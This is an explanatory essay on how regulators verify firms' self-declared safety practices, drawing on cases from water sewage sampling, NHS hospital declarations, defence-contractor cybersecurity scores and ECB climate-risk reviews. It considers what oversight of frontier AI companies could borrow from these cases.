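# How Supervisors Verify Self-Reported Safety Practices, and What Frontier AI Could Borrow

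## Why supervisors do not rely on a firm's own word

Many regulators ask firms for a self-declaration, a statement of whether they follow a safety rule, a technical standard or a commitment of their own. Public bodies then check part of what firms have declared by reading documents, comparing firms, visiting premises or going through individual records. The practice is common in banking, nuclear power, aviation and environmental protection.

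Water companies in England have worked under an arrangement of this kind since 2009. Until then the Environment Agency, which issues the permits for sewage treatment works, was responsible for sampling the treated wastewater to check that each works met its permit. That year the companies took over the sampling and began reporting the results themselves, under a scheme called operator self-monitoring. Under a rule that proved very important, a visit counted as a pass if the sampler found no wastewater flowing at the sampling point, and nobody had to come back another day.

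In July 2016 Southern Water, which runs 365 treatment works in south-east England, reported 99.3% compliance in its annual report, the best figure in its history. Of the 293 works with numerical limits in their permits, only 2 had failed. Ofwat (2019), the water industry's economic regulator, later found that staff had been staging no-flow visits, in which the sampler finds nothing to test. They worked out when the next sample was due, which the company should have kept from them, and then sent the wastewater by tanker to another works or recirculated it within the same one. The company reviewed 584 no-flow events from 2010 to 2017 and rated 99 as very likely staged and another 71 as probably staged. Counting those as failures raised the number of failed works from 2 to 6 for 2015–16, and from 5 to 12 for 2013–14.

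The sampling results alone did not expose the practice. The Environment Agency was already looking into problems with the company's data when Ofwat used a legal power in June 2017 to demand internal papers, including board minutes. While collecting old emails to comply, the company found messages in which employees discussed the practice.

The Environment Agency's *Record £90m fine for Southern Water following EA prosecution* reports that a court fined the company £90 million in 2021 for 6,971 illegal sewage discharges, after hearing that it had deliberately given a misleading picture of its compliance. In July 2026 the Agency announced a second prosecution, over the no-flow events, in *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*. Four former employees, including a former chief executive, are charged with conspiracy to defraud; no court had tried the allegations at the time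 of the announcement. The Agency has also tightened the self-monitoring scheme. Companies must now reschedule a sample when there is no flow, and Agency staff shadow the companies' samplers and have begun taking their own samples for comparison. The government has promised to end self-monitoring. Water UK, the industry's trade body, has also asked it to do so, arguing in *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring* that the public has no faith in the system.

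### Why regulators ask firms to declare, and why they check

Supervisors use self-declarations mainly because there are so many firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in British finance, supervises around 35,500 firms, according to its *Supervision* page. It could not send examiners to all of them every year. Supervisors can watch only a handful closely. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank groups, according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Even teams of that size depend on the bank to select and summarise material, because there is too much to read.

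Another reason to use self-reports is that the people who run a treatment works or a trading desk know how it operates and where the records are. A regulator would have to hire people much like them to find out independently. A declaration also has some legal force, because deliberate misreporting usually counts as fraud and carries heavy punishment. This is one reason environmental agencies tend to regard self-reports as useful.

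But a firm that knows more than its regulator is also hard to take at its word, because it gains from a good report. Southern Water's figures spared it about £75 million in penalties when Ofwat set the company's prices.

It is difficult to measure how much firms in general leave out of their reports, because inspectors usually go where they already expect problems. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, avoided this problem with a field experiment in Norway. The environmental agency assigned different kinds of audit at random, without the firms knowing they were part of an experiment. On-site audits found more violations than self-audits did. The experiment was small, and its result does not fully separate dishonesty from carelessness, because a firm that misunderstands a rule will also report that it has complied. But either one makes the reports less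 reliable for a regulator.

The people who sign a declaration may be badly informed. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that directors, senior managers and most employees of an AI company may know little more than outsiders about how it carries out its safety policies. At Southern Water, the false information about performance circulated inside the company as well as outside it.

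### Supervision, enforcement and audit

A supervisor is a public body that can obtain non-public information from firms and decide how to act on it. Wills traces both powers to the oversight of banks in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening an investigation. They can then choose a response that fits what they find, whether informal advice, a required change, a delay to a new product, or a formal penalty.

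Enforcement is narrower than supervision because it starts from a suspected breach of a rule, whereas a supervisor may object to a practice that no rule forbids. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, a professor at Harvard Law School, notes that American bank examiners in the nineteenth century could press a bank to give up an imprudent practice even when it had broken no law. He explains the need for such a function by comparing banks with factories. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so the rules set minimum levels of things that are visible, such as capital. A balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent but reveals little about how carefully it chose the borrowers, so someone has to inspect the bank.

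Financial auditors also examine a company on site, but their purpose is to judge whether its accounts give a fair picture under accounting standards. The company pays for the audit, and the auditor addresses the opinion mainly to its shareholders. A dissatisfied auditor can qualify that opinion or resign, but cannot order the company to run its business differently.

Wills lists several drawbacks of giving supervisors discretion, including arbitrary decisions, deference to an industry that pays better than the state, and uncertainty among firms about what will satisfy the supervisor. In the longer article behind that post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision should be used only where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective. Tarullo is more pessimistic and expects bank supervision to fail significantly from time to time, even under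 officials who want it to be strong.

### What a check can establish

To judge a firm's claim that it has a safety practice, a supervisor has to ask whether the practice exists, whether it covers all the relevant risk, and whether it works in daily operation. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another, and each requires different evidence.

Southern Water had a sampling programme with a schedule and samplers, and it sent the results to the Environment Agency. A reviewer could have confirmed all of this from documents alone.

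The sampling was weaker on coverage, because the samples came from wastewater at the end of treatment and could not detect sewage that left a works before treatment was complete. The company's own review of its 2016 data indicated that 165 works had released wastewater into the environment at least once while treating less than their permits required. To find such a gap, a supervisor needs a list of risks that is independent of the firm's list of controls.

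The programme failed completely in operation because the staff whose work it was meant to test knew when the samplers were coming. No description of the procedure would have revealed that. The evidence was in emails, tanker records and flow data.

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a review of an AI company into four kinds. Structural information, such as published policies and organisation charts, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it has turned those intentions into processes. Operational information, which includes interviews with staff, shows whether people follow the processes. Technical information comes from the systems themselves. The cheapest review they describe uses only structural sources, so it can establish little more than that a practice exists on paper.

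A compliance review examines whether a firm does what it said it would do, while an adequacy review examines whether those commitments are enough to control the risk. A gap in coverage can be a problem of either kind. If a firm promised to test every site and skips some, it has failed to comply. If the promise never mentioned those sites, the firm may be fully compliant with an inadequate promise.

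The standard warning against confusing compliance with safety comes from banking. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all failed in the spring of 2023, and were among the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal size. Tarullo notes that all three appear to have been mostly in compliance with the applicable rules before they deteriorated. They would have done well in even a perfect compliance review. The water industry's old no-flow rule had the same defect on a small scale, since a works that genuinely had no flow passed a test that nobody had carried out.

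### When false reporting pays

Economists usually analyse the decision to misreport with a simple model that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Let G be what a firm gains from a false report, p the probability that someone detects it, and F the penalty that follows. False reporting does not pay when

p × F > G

If a false report is worth 10 million to a firm and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed 100 million to deter it, because 10% of 100 million equals the firm's gain. If better checking raises the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty above 20 million is enough. If the law caps the penalty at 40 million, the chance of detection must be higher than 25%.

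Southern Water's case shows how demanding the condition is. Ofwat could fine the company at most 10% of the relevant turnover, or roughly £56 million. That is less than the £75 million in penalties the company avoided, so a fine alone would not have deterred even a company that was certain to be caught. Ofwat set a penalty of £37.7 million, then cut it to £3 million in return for rebates to customers. The company also had to give back £91.2 million for the penalties it had escaped. Altogether it paid or returned about £126 million. At that total, the expected loss exceeds the £75 million gain only if the chance of detection is above about 60%. Adding the £90 million criminal fine for the discharges lowers the threshold to about 35%. These comparisons are rough because they mix sums from different years and leave out whatever the company saved by putting off repairs.

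The model is crude in other ways too. Telle, in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, observes that if the chance of detection never changes, a firm that is caught can pay the fine and carry on as before; it has more reason to stop if the regulator will inspect known offenders more often. Firms also seem to behave better than the formula predicts, a puzzle known as the Harrington paradox. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found what at first looked like the same pattern in Norway, where inspections were infrequent and both fines and serious violations were rare. They argue that the puzzle largely disappears once one separates serious violations from minor ones, for which enforcement was lax.

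In the Norwegian experiment, announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, while an actual audit substantially improved a firm's later compliance. Telle links the first result to the agency's habit of issuing warnings. This fits the formula, because if detection usually leads only to a warning, F is close to zero and raising p achieves very little.

Under a voluntary commitment, a firm faces no fine for a false statement unless the statement also breaks some other law, for instance by deceiving investors. Without a fine, F consists only of damage to the firm's reputation, which can be large. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British authorities announced penalties against listed firms between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities at that time generally said nothing in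 public until a case was closed, so the reaction to the news was unusually easy to isolate. On average, the firms lost about nine times the fine in market value.

However, the loss appeared only where the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When the victims were third parties who did not trade with the firm, the share price did not react. The proposed explanation is that customers and investors have no reason to change their terms with a firm that has wronged somebody else. In a column for VoxEU, the three economists conclude that official penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties. A voluntary commitment that protects third parties has no official penalty to increase. Moreover, in all the cases they studied, an authority had investigated and published its conclusion. Without such an authority, p shrinks along with F.

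Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, know far more about their safety practices than outsiders do. They also gain from being thought careful, while many of the people whom a severe accident would harm are third parties. Their published safety frameworks are largely voluntary. So is the accord on internal controls and audits that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

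### The order of the checks

Supervisors cannot raise the chance of detection everywhere at once, so they tend to begin with broad, cheap checks and keep expensive ones for firms or practices that have given them cause for doubt. After reading what firms have already submitted, a supervisor may run a thematic review, asking many firms the same question, checking their answers and comparing them on a common scale, such as the one the European Central Bank uses for banks. A deep dive examines one practice in detail at one or a few firms, usually because an earlier check raised doubts. In an on-site inspection, inspectors work at the firm with its staff, systems and records. In a file review, examiners read a selection of individual case records to see whether staff followed the stated procedure. They can combine this with a known-case test, in which they run cases through a control when they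 already know the correct outcome.

Supervisors usually follow this sequence, but not always. The FCA's specialist teams, for example, make site visits during thematic reviews, and inspectors often read files while on site.

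## Checking declarations from the desk and choosing whom to inspect

In a desk check, a supervisor tests a firm's declaration without visiting the firm. The supervisor compares the declaration with the firm's own evidence, data from other sources and what similar firms have declared, and looks for claims that do not fit. This usually produces a list of doubts rather than a verdict, and supervisors mainly use the list to decide where to send inspectors.

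The Healthcare Commission, which regulated health services in England from 2004 to 2009, ran a large scheme of this kind called the annual health check. From 2005/06, every National Health Service (NHS) trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services, had to publicly declare whether it complied with the government's core standards. There were about 570 trusts and just over 40 standards, so the Commission received more than 20,000 claims a year. It cross-checked the claims against other data and planned to inspect about one trust in five.

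### From declaration to inspection list

The wording comes first, because a supervisor can compare answers only if every firm has answered the same question. For each standard, a trust could declare only compliance or non-compliance and could not add comments. This made the answers easy to compare, but many standards required only that a trust have a system, not that the system work. One required "systems in place" to ensure that patients had suitable information about how to complain, and in 2005/06 only 22 trusts declared that they did not meet it. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) later examined why regulators had failed to notice dangerous care at one trust. Marcia Fry, a Commission official, told the inquiry she believed many trusts knew they were poor at giving patients this information and had chosen to read the standard literally.

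Somebody senior then has to sign the declaration. The Commission recommended that all board members sign, including the non-executive directors, although this did not always happen. Signing makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance later and gives them a reason to ask questions beforehand. Una O'Brien, then a senior manager at University College London Hospitals, recalled that the board there demanded rigorous justification before approving the first declaration.

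The next step is to request the evidence behind the answers. The annual health check was weak here because trusts had to keep their evidence ready for inspectors but did not have to submit it. They did have to invite comments from local bodies, such as council health committees, and publish them unedited. A supervisor that doesn't request evidence is not in a much better position than the compilers of public scorecards of AI companies, who depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

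The supervisor also needs data from elsewhere. For 2006/07 the Commission had 1,267 items of information from more than 60 sources, including death rates, surveys of patients and staff, and reports by other agencies. To use them together it had to put them on one scale. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe how it did this with a measure called a Z-score:

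z = (y − t) / s

Here y is the trust's figure and t is the target or the national average. The standard error, s, is how far chance would typically move the figure of a trust performing exactly at t. Suppose 10% of patients nationally have to return to hospital after an operation, the figure at one trust is 12%, and s is 0.5 percentage points. Then z is (12 − 10)/0.5 = 4, which chance alone would almost never produce.

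However, trusts also differ for reasons that have little to do with poor care, such as having sicker patients. Large trusts have so much data that even small differences of this kind look significant. The Commission's analysts could allow for this by adding the ordinary spread between trusts, τ, to the calculation:

z = (y − t) / √(s² + τ²)

If τ is 1.5 percentage points, the trust in the example scores only about 1.3, which is unremarkable.

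Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. If ten unrelated indicators are each one standard error worse than average, their combined score is about 3.2 (√10), although none of them would attract attention alone. If the indicators overlap, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined score falls to about 1.3. Without a correction for this overlap, a trust could look alarming because ten datasets had all recorded the same problem.

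Finally, the analysts looked for standards where a trust had declared compliance but the data suggested otherwise. After considering how relevant and reliable the data were, they could label such a standard "potential undeclared non-compliance". The Commission ranked the trusts by the number of these labels and inspected the 10% with the most. It also inspected a random sample of the others, originally 10% and later 7.5%. Inspectors generally examined five standards at each trust. A trust that had wrongly declared compliance lost points in its annual rating. A trust that admitted a failing was less likely to be visited, which gave boards some reason to be honest.

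Other supervisors rely more on comparing firms' answers with one another, as the European Central Bank did with banks' self-assessments in 2021.

### Mid Staffordshire

The trust that ran Stafford Hospital submitted its declaration for 2006/07 on 30 April 2007. It claimed compliance with 41 of the 44 core standards, including those on hygiene and on learning from safety incidents. Six weeks earlier, its board had changed one answer from non-compliant to compliant. That answer was about whether clinicians kept their skills up to date, and the reason for the change is unclear from the minutes.

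The Commission's cross-check produced a good deal of evidence against the declaration. The trust was much as expected on 903 items and better than expected on 61, but it did worse, or drew a negative comment, on 77. Death rates in five groups of diagnoses were much worse than expected, and so were patients' answers about whether the wards were clean and whether doctors and nurses washed their hands. The analysts gave the death rates less weight because they were a year old. Even so, the trust ranked high enough for a risk-based inspection.

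Two assessors from outside the area visited on 18 July 2007 to check five standards. They judged the hospital's cleanliness from 24 documents, including cleaning schedules, policies and an agreement with the local patients' forum, and did not inspect the wards. They noted that the forum carried out its own visits, but they did not mention the concerns it had raised afterwards. They also relied on a letter in which the Commission itself had praised the trust's progress on infection control. The trust had already quoted this letter in its declaration. The letter followed a visit six months earlier, when officials had not inspected the wards either.

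The assessors concluded that the trust complied with all five standards. They had not asked about death rates, although they were visiting partly because of them. Because the result was favourable, the Commission gave less weight to the trust's bad indicators in the next year's check.

A separate programme for monitoring death rates led the Commission to the problems. In the summer and autumn of 2007, it produced a series of alerts about the trust. The trust attributed the alerts to errors in how it had recorded patients' conditions, but gave too little detail to support that explanation. In March 2008 the Commission opened a full investigation, in which its staff and outside experts interviewed over 300 people and read the case notes of 30 patients who had died.

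The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) found that deaths among adults admitted as emergencies had been 27% to 45% above the expected number in each of the three years to 2007/08. Receptionists with no clinical training were usually the first to assess patients arriving at the emergency department. On the ward that took patients from there, nurses had not been trained to read the heart monitors and sometimes turned them off. Heather Wood, who led the investigation, concluded that the trust had been in "chaos" at the time of the July 2007 visit. She blamed the system the assessors had to apply rather than the assessors themselves.

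The desk check partly worked, because it put the trust on the inspection list. The inspection was the greater failure. It repeated the desk check on the hospital's premises, with assessors resolving contradictory evidence by reading more of the trust's own documents.

In mid-2006 a Commission official had already recorded that an external audit report was inconsistent with the trust's previous declaration. The official accepted the trust's assurances that it was dealing with its governance problems, and the Commission took no further action until a year later, when it used the information to select the trust for inspection. The Public Inquiry considered that the discrepancy should have raised the question of whether the Commission could rely on the trust's declarations at all.

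### Why some inspections should be random

A supervisor that inspects only the firms that look risky learns how often those firms make false declarations, but not how often other firms do, or whether its selection method is any better than choosing at random. The Commission kept a random group partly to answer these questions.

In 2005/06, the first year of the annual health check, the Commission downgraded the ratings of 55 trusts as a result of visits. That is about 10% of all trusts, but close to half of those visited if the Commission inspected one in five as planned. The figure combines trusts chosen for their risk with trusts chosen at random, so it is a poor guide to either group. Spiegelhalter and colleagues cite a more informative 2006 comparison by Martin Bardsley and others at the Commission. Inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked at high-risk trusts and 13% at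 randomly chosen trusts. Targeting by risk worked better for some standards than for others.

By this measure, targeted inspections found false declarations at twice the rate of random ones, but they would still have missed most of them. If 1,000 declarations of compliance were spread evenly across the trusts, the high-risk tenth would account for 100, of which 26 would be false. The other 900 would include about 117 false ones, so more than four-fifths of the false declarations would lie outside the high-risk group. This estimate is rough because inspectors tended to pick the standards that looked most doubtful, but no estimate would be possible without the random group.

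Random visits also let inspectors look at standards for which there was little or no data. When a visit uncovered a problem that the screening had missed, the analysts used the result to choose better indicators for the next round. Random selection also helps deter firms that work out how to stay off a risk-based list, because they can still be drawn at random. Without random selection, these firms would face no chance of detection, and no penalty, however large, could deter them.

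Norway's environmental agency used random selection because it knew little about how well firms complied. In 2007 it began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, which it had largely neglected until then. It had a list of about 2,000 importers but could audit only a couple of hundred a year. It sorted the firms into groups and drew more heavily from those that could do the most harm. Within each group, it randomly selected which firms to audit and how to audit them.

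Telle concluded from this experiment that self-audits reveal fewer violations than visits. Firms in the self-audit group filled in a form and posted it to the agency, while an official visited the other firms and filled in the same form there. The agency found violations in 30% of the 420 self-audits and in 54% of the 114 on-site audits. Since the two groups should have been about equally compliant, the self-audits missed roughly four in ten of the offending firms that a visit would have caught. The agency did not record how serious the violations were, so the missed ones may have been mostly minor.

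Compliance also improved considerably after an audit. Among firms audited the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of the others. The improvement was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. A supervisor that selects firms only by risk would struggle to measure such effects, because the firms it visits already differ from the rest.

Risk scores can also stop working, or never work at all. According to *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, the Mid Staffordshire inquiry led to a new screening tool called Intelligent Monitoring. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which replaced the Healthcare Commission in 2009, used it to score each hospital trust on about 150 indicators. Each indicator was scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The trust's overall score was its total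 as a percentage of the worst possible total.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring*, compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections by large expert teams. They counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors gave it either of the two lowest ratings. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of the 50 inspections (78%) at trusts with high risk scores and 43 of the 53 (81%) at trusts with low scores. The tool's predictions were right 47.6% of the time, whereas assuming that every trust was performing poorly would have been right about 80% of the time. The tool was slightly better at identifying the very worst trusts, but it placed only 6 of the 13 in the highest risk band.

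It is not clear why this tool did so much worse than the earlier one. The Healthcare Commission had matched its data to individual standards and asked whether a particular declaration was false, while Intelligent Monitoring gave every indicator equal weight in a single score for a whole trust. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the tool may have been too simple, that data for a whole trust may hide poor care in one part of it, or that statistics and inspectors may measure different things. Their comparison has a weakness, because the CQC did not choose the order of inspections at random and may have used other intelligence to bring some forward. They argue that if no better tool can be found, it may be better to inspect every trust in turn or to choose at random.

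Targeting also helps less when nearly all firms are alike. English family doctors' practices showed the reverse of the pattern in hospitals, with 72% of 1,350 practices rated "good". Picker, a health charity, found that predictions based on patient surveys were no more accurate than assuming that every practice was good. Some survey questions could still identify practices at higher risk of a poor rating, which would help a regulator decide where to go first. It is therefore often more useful to compare how many problems inspectors find at the firms a screening method selects and at firms chosen at random than to measure the method's overall accuracy. This comparison again requires a random group.

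### Self-scored cybersecurity in US defence contracts

The US Department of Defense has had similar difficulties with its suppliers. Since late 2020, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have generally had to score themselves against a list of 110 security requirements and file the result in a government database. A contractor scores 110 if it meets every requirement and loses between one and five points for each one it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. Government assessors can check a score at two levels. In the lighter check, they read the contractor's security plan and discuss it with staff. In the more thorough check, they also verify that the controls are in place and ask for demonstrations.

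A self-score can be far from the truth. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle allegations of cybersecurity fraud. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. A desk check would have struggled to catch the error, because a score of 104 is plausible and nothing in the database contradicted it. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit.

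The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which lets it make an assessment a condition of winning a contract. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many of those with more sensitive information need a three-year certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and government assessors examine the small group with the highest requirements. A senior official at every contractor must affirm each year that the company still complies.

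The contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025 and was to be phased in over three years. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment. In the second phase, set to start on 10 November 2026, the department would begin to require outside certification more widely. CMMC keeps the signed declaration and adds an independent assessment where a false declaration would do more damage.

### Consistent false accounts

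A desk check looks for contradictions and unsupported claims, so it may find nothing wrong with an account that is false but consistent. Southern Water's sampling results agreed with its compliance figures because the company had produced both.

A firm can create such an account without forging anything. Robert Cleary, who led the Healthcare Commission's assessment of trusts against the standards, told the Public Inquiry that trusts had to show that information had actually passed through their safety systems, not just that the systems existed. But a board could present a few cases in which its system had worked, and the Commission could not tell from the documents that these were unrepresentative. It then depended on other people to tell it that something was wrong.

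For this reason, the most valuable data in a desk check are those the firm does not control, such as surveys of its customers and staff, complaints, and other agencies' records, but these are often scarce. The Commission had little or no relevant data for some of its standards, and it could discount what it did have as out of date. Even the death rates at Mid Staffordshire depended on how the trust had coded its patients' illnesses, so the trust could dispute them. Having a lot of data does not solve the problem either, because reassuring indicators can hide the few worrying ones.

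Checking documents can also penalise firms that do good work but keep poor records. The primary care trust for South Staffordshire, which was responsible for another hospital, took the Commission's representatives to see that the building had been rebuilt to meet the standard. It could not produce the required paperwork, so the Commission judged it non-compliant. In 2007 that trust was rated "weak" for the quality of its services, while Mid Staffordshire, which had its documents in order, passed.

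## Running a thematic review across many firms

A thematic review compares many firms' answers to the same question. It can show a supervisor how common a problem is and how well firms have dealt with it, while a desk check can raise doubts about one firm's declaration but reveals little about other firms. Thematic reviews are particularly useful for new risks, because supervisors may not know what good practice is until they have seen how a whole industry approaches the problem.

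### The usual steps

Thematic reviews have no standard format. *Tool 7*, from a toolkit for financial supervisors by the World Bank-based organisation CGAP, illustrates this with two reviews of how firms handle complaints. In 2014 the FCA sent self-assessment questionnaires to 15 firms and five trade bodies and asked for documents to read in its own offices. In 2020 Canada's financial consumer agency spent about seven months on the same subject, reading banks' complaint files, interviewing their staff and commissioning a survey of 5,000 customers.

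The steps are similar at any scale. The supervisor first chooses a question and breaks it into points it can check. For example, one question CGAP suggests is whether the staff who decide complaints are independent of the commercial departments, which is much easier to establish than something as vague as whether a firm handles complaints well. If no detailed rule exists, the supervisor also needs to publish what it expects, since otherwise each firm will measure itself against its own standard.

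The supervisor then sends every firm the same questionnaire and asks for documents that support its answers. CGAP advises supervisors to collect the answers and documents before they interview anyone or visit a firm. Interviewers who have read a firm's policies can ask how staff applied them in a particular case, rather than what the policies are.

The supervisor then scores the answers, preferably against fixed levels of practice. Scoring firms by their distance from the average hides any failing that most of them share. The Healthcare Commission's Z-scores had this weakness whenever the analysts measured trusts against the national figure.

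Once the scores are comparable, the supervisor looks for outliers and industry-wide weaknesses. It usually writes privately to individual firms about their shortcomings and publishes general findings, often with examples of good practice.

### Banks assess their own climate risks

In 2021 and 2022, the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out an unusually thorough thematic review of how banks manage climate and environmental risks. Some of these risks are physical, such as floods that damage the houses securing a bank's mortgages. Others come from the transition to a low-carbon economy, which may leave a coal-fired power company unable to repay its loans.

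In November 2020 the ECB published a guide on climate-related and environmental risks. It set out 13 expectations for banks, on topics such as strategy, the board's duties, internal reporting, lending and public disclosure. One was that banks should consider these risks at every relevant stage of granting credit. The guide explained how the ECB interpreted existing law and did not create new binding rules.

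The ECB then asked 112 banks to assess themselves against the guide. A questionnaire in February 2021 covered their current practices, and another in May their plans for improvement. The banks also sent documents such as business strategies and lending policies, which supervisors assessed on 129 points.

The banks were fairly frank about their shortcomings. According to the ECB's *The state of climate and environmental risk management in the banking sector* (2021), they rated 90% of their own practices as only partly in line with the ECB's expectations or not in line at all. They were less reliable about whether their risks were material, meaning large enough to matter to the bank. About two-fifths either reported no material risk or had not assessed it, and the ECB found that none of the banks reporting no material risk had done an adequate assessment. Nearly all the banks with a thorough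 assessment expected a material impact within three to five years.

A supervisor reading only one bank's answer could easily have accepted that the bank had little exposure. The pattern across 112 banks made such answers much harder to believe. The pattern is not conclusive, because the ECB decided which assessments were thorough and already thought the risks were widespread, so it may have been more demanding of banks that disagreed.

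Comparing answers within the questionnaire also revealed some practices with little substance. The ECB found that 43% of banks had written these risks into the board's responsibilities, but only 14% covered them in risk reports to the board. So at least 29% of banks had made their boards responsible for these risks without covering them in the boards' risk reports. Banks often blamed slow progress on a lack of data, yet only 7% had developed a way to work out what data they needed.

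The ECB discussed the results with each bank and then sent it a letter listing its main shortcomings and comparing it with its peers.

### Scores and case studies in the 2022 review

The following year, the ECB and national authorities reviewed 186 banks. The ECB was directly responsible for 107 large banks, and national authorities in eight countries assessed 79 smaller ones. All the large banks answered questions on four core subjects, which were strategy, governance, overall risk management and how they assessed their own exposure. The ECB added questions on credit, market or operational risk where relevant to a bank's business. It assessed credit risk at 94 banks but market risk at only 19.

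The 2021 exercise had concentrated on whether banks had adopted reasonable practices. It also revealed that these practices often left out important risks or parts of the business. The ECB's *Walking the talk* (2022), the report on the second review, describes how supervisors therefore gave separate scores for three qualities:

| Quality | What supervisors assessed | Possible scores, from worst to best |
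|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Whether the practice exists and how good it is | Red flag, basic, emerging, leading |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it covers all the business and all the risks that matter | Not comprehensive, major gaps, minor gaps, comprehensive |
| Effectiveness | Whether the bank applies it in practice | Not effective, partially effective, mostly effective, effective |

The ECB gives the example of a mortgage lender that also has a small portfolio of corporate loans. If the lender manages transition risk for the corporate loans but not for the mortgages, it has a major gap in coverage, however advanced its methods are.

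Supervisors could judge soundness, and to some extent comprehensiveness, from the questionnaires and documents. To judge effectiveness, they held case-study interviews, in which a bank had to show how it had applied its policies to several actual clients.

For the interviews on specific risks, the supervisors themselves chose clients from among the bank's largest that might be at elevated risk. They found these clients partly by using an open-source tool and a dataset of companies' production capacity and five-year plans. The tool compared these plans with a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. In one anonymised example, a power company had expanded its coal capacity in 2021 and had no concrete plans to add other capacity until 2025. A company like this is more likely to suffer if governments restrict coal, so its bank should have noticed the risk.

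The supervisors requested the bank's files on the chosen clients and interviewed the bank about them. They then compared its account with the credit files to see whether the bank had identified and assessed the risk and done anything to reduce it.

Unlike the trusts that the Healthcare Commission checked, the banks could not choose favourable cases, and the supervisors had information about the clients that did not come from the banks. However, the supervisors examined only a handful of clients at each bank and chose large, risky ones, so the results do not show what proportion of a bank's loans followed its procedures.

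### What the checks added

More than 85% of the banks had at least basic practices for most of the subjects in the review. But the ECB concluded from case studies and documents that 55% of the large banks had not put their practices into effect, or had done so only partially. It rated 13% as fully effective. Some banks had written a policy and then declared the relevant clients outside its scope. Others ignored information they had about a client's climate risk when deciding on a loan, or did not apply the policy to large parts of their business. A questionnaire about policies would probably not have revealed these failures.

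The ECB also found blind spots in how 96% of the banks identified their risks, and it considered 60% of these to be major gaps. Many banks looked only at a particular hazard for a particular type of loan, such as flooding for mortgages in one country.

Twenty-one of the 107 banks did not report any material exposure. The ECB called it remarkable that none of them had fully covered its main risk types and portfolios. This is weaker evidence than the similar 2021 finding, because by 2022 nearly every bank fell short on coverage. Only about four of the 107 had no blind spots. If having no blind spots is roughly the same as full coverage, 21 banks picked at random would have had about a 40% chance of all falling short. The result gives good reason to distrust the 21 banks' conclusions, but it does not show that their assessments were worse than the other banks'.

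The supervisors could also check whether banks had kept to the plans they submitted in 2021. They judged that 93% had made some progress but only 29% had made substantial progress. In a fifth of cases, banks acknowledged that they had not completed actions their boards had approved.

Access to internal documents also let the ECB compare banks' own assessments with what they told the public. *Walking the talk* (2023), the ECB's slides for the industry, reports that a separate check of disclosures found a third of banks had not clearly disclosed that they were materially exposed, although their internal assessments showed that they were, an omission nobody could have detected from published documents.

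Each large bank received another letter, which listed about 25 shortcomings on average. These could include having no indicators for climate risk or leaving risk managers' responsibilities unclear. The letters set a deadline for fixing each one. The ECB used the date in the bank's own plan if the plan was adequate and the date reasonable, and otherwise chose one itself. Banks generally had until March 2023 to complete a sound assessment of their exposure, until the end of 2023 to include climate risk in their management, and until the end of 2024 to meet all the expectations.

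The ECB imposed binding requirements on more than 30 banks for the most serious weaknesses. At a few banks, the findings also affected the overall supervisory score, which influences how much capital a bank must hold.

### Whether the review changed the banks

Banks' practices have improved a great deal since then, by the ECB's own measure. *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* (Elderson, 2025), by the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, reports that the share of banks with no practices in place fell from 25% in 2022 to 5% at the end of 2024, while the share with leading practices rose from 3% to 56%.

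These figures measure soundness only. A bank counts as having a leading practice even if it applies the practice to a small part of its business, and Elderson reports that banks often leave out relevant loans, regions and types of risk. A year later, Elderson (2026) writes in *Good practices for advancing climate and nature-related risk management* that every bank under ECB supervision now has the basic structures in place, but that more work is still needed to apply sound practices across all important portfolios. The published scores therefore show the most improvement on the quality that is easiest to demonstrate with documents, and they do not measure how many of the 55% have since begun to follow their own policies.

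It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement the review caused. In 2022 the same banks took a climate stress test, estimating their losses under various scenarios. Some also had a targeted review of their commercial property loans. After the first deadline in 2023, the ECB issued 28 binding decisions, 22 of them with the threat of periodic penalties. A new EU law requiring banks to plan for these risks was also coming. All the large banks took part in the review, so there are no unreviewed large banks to compare them with.

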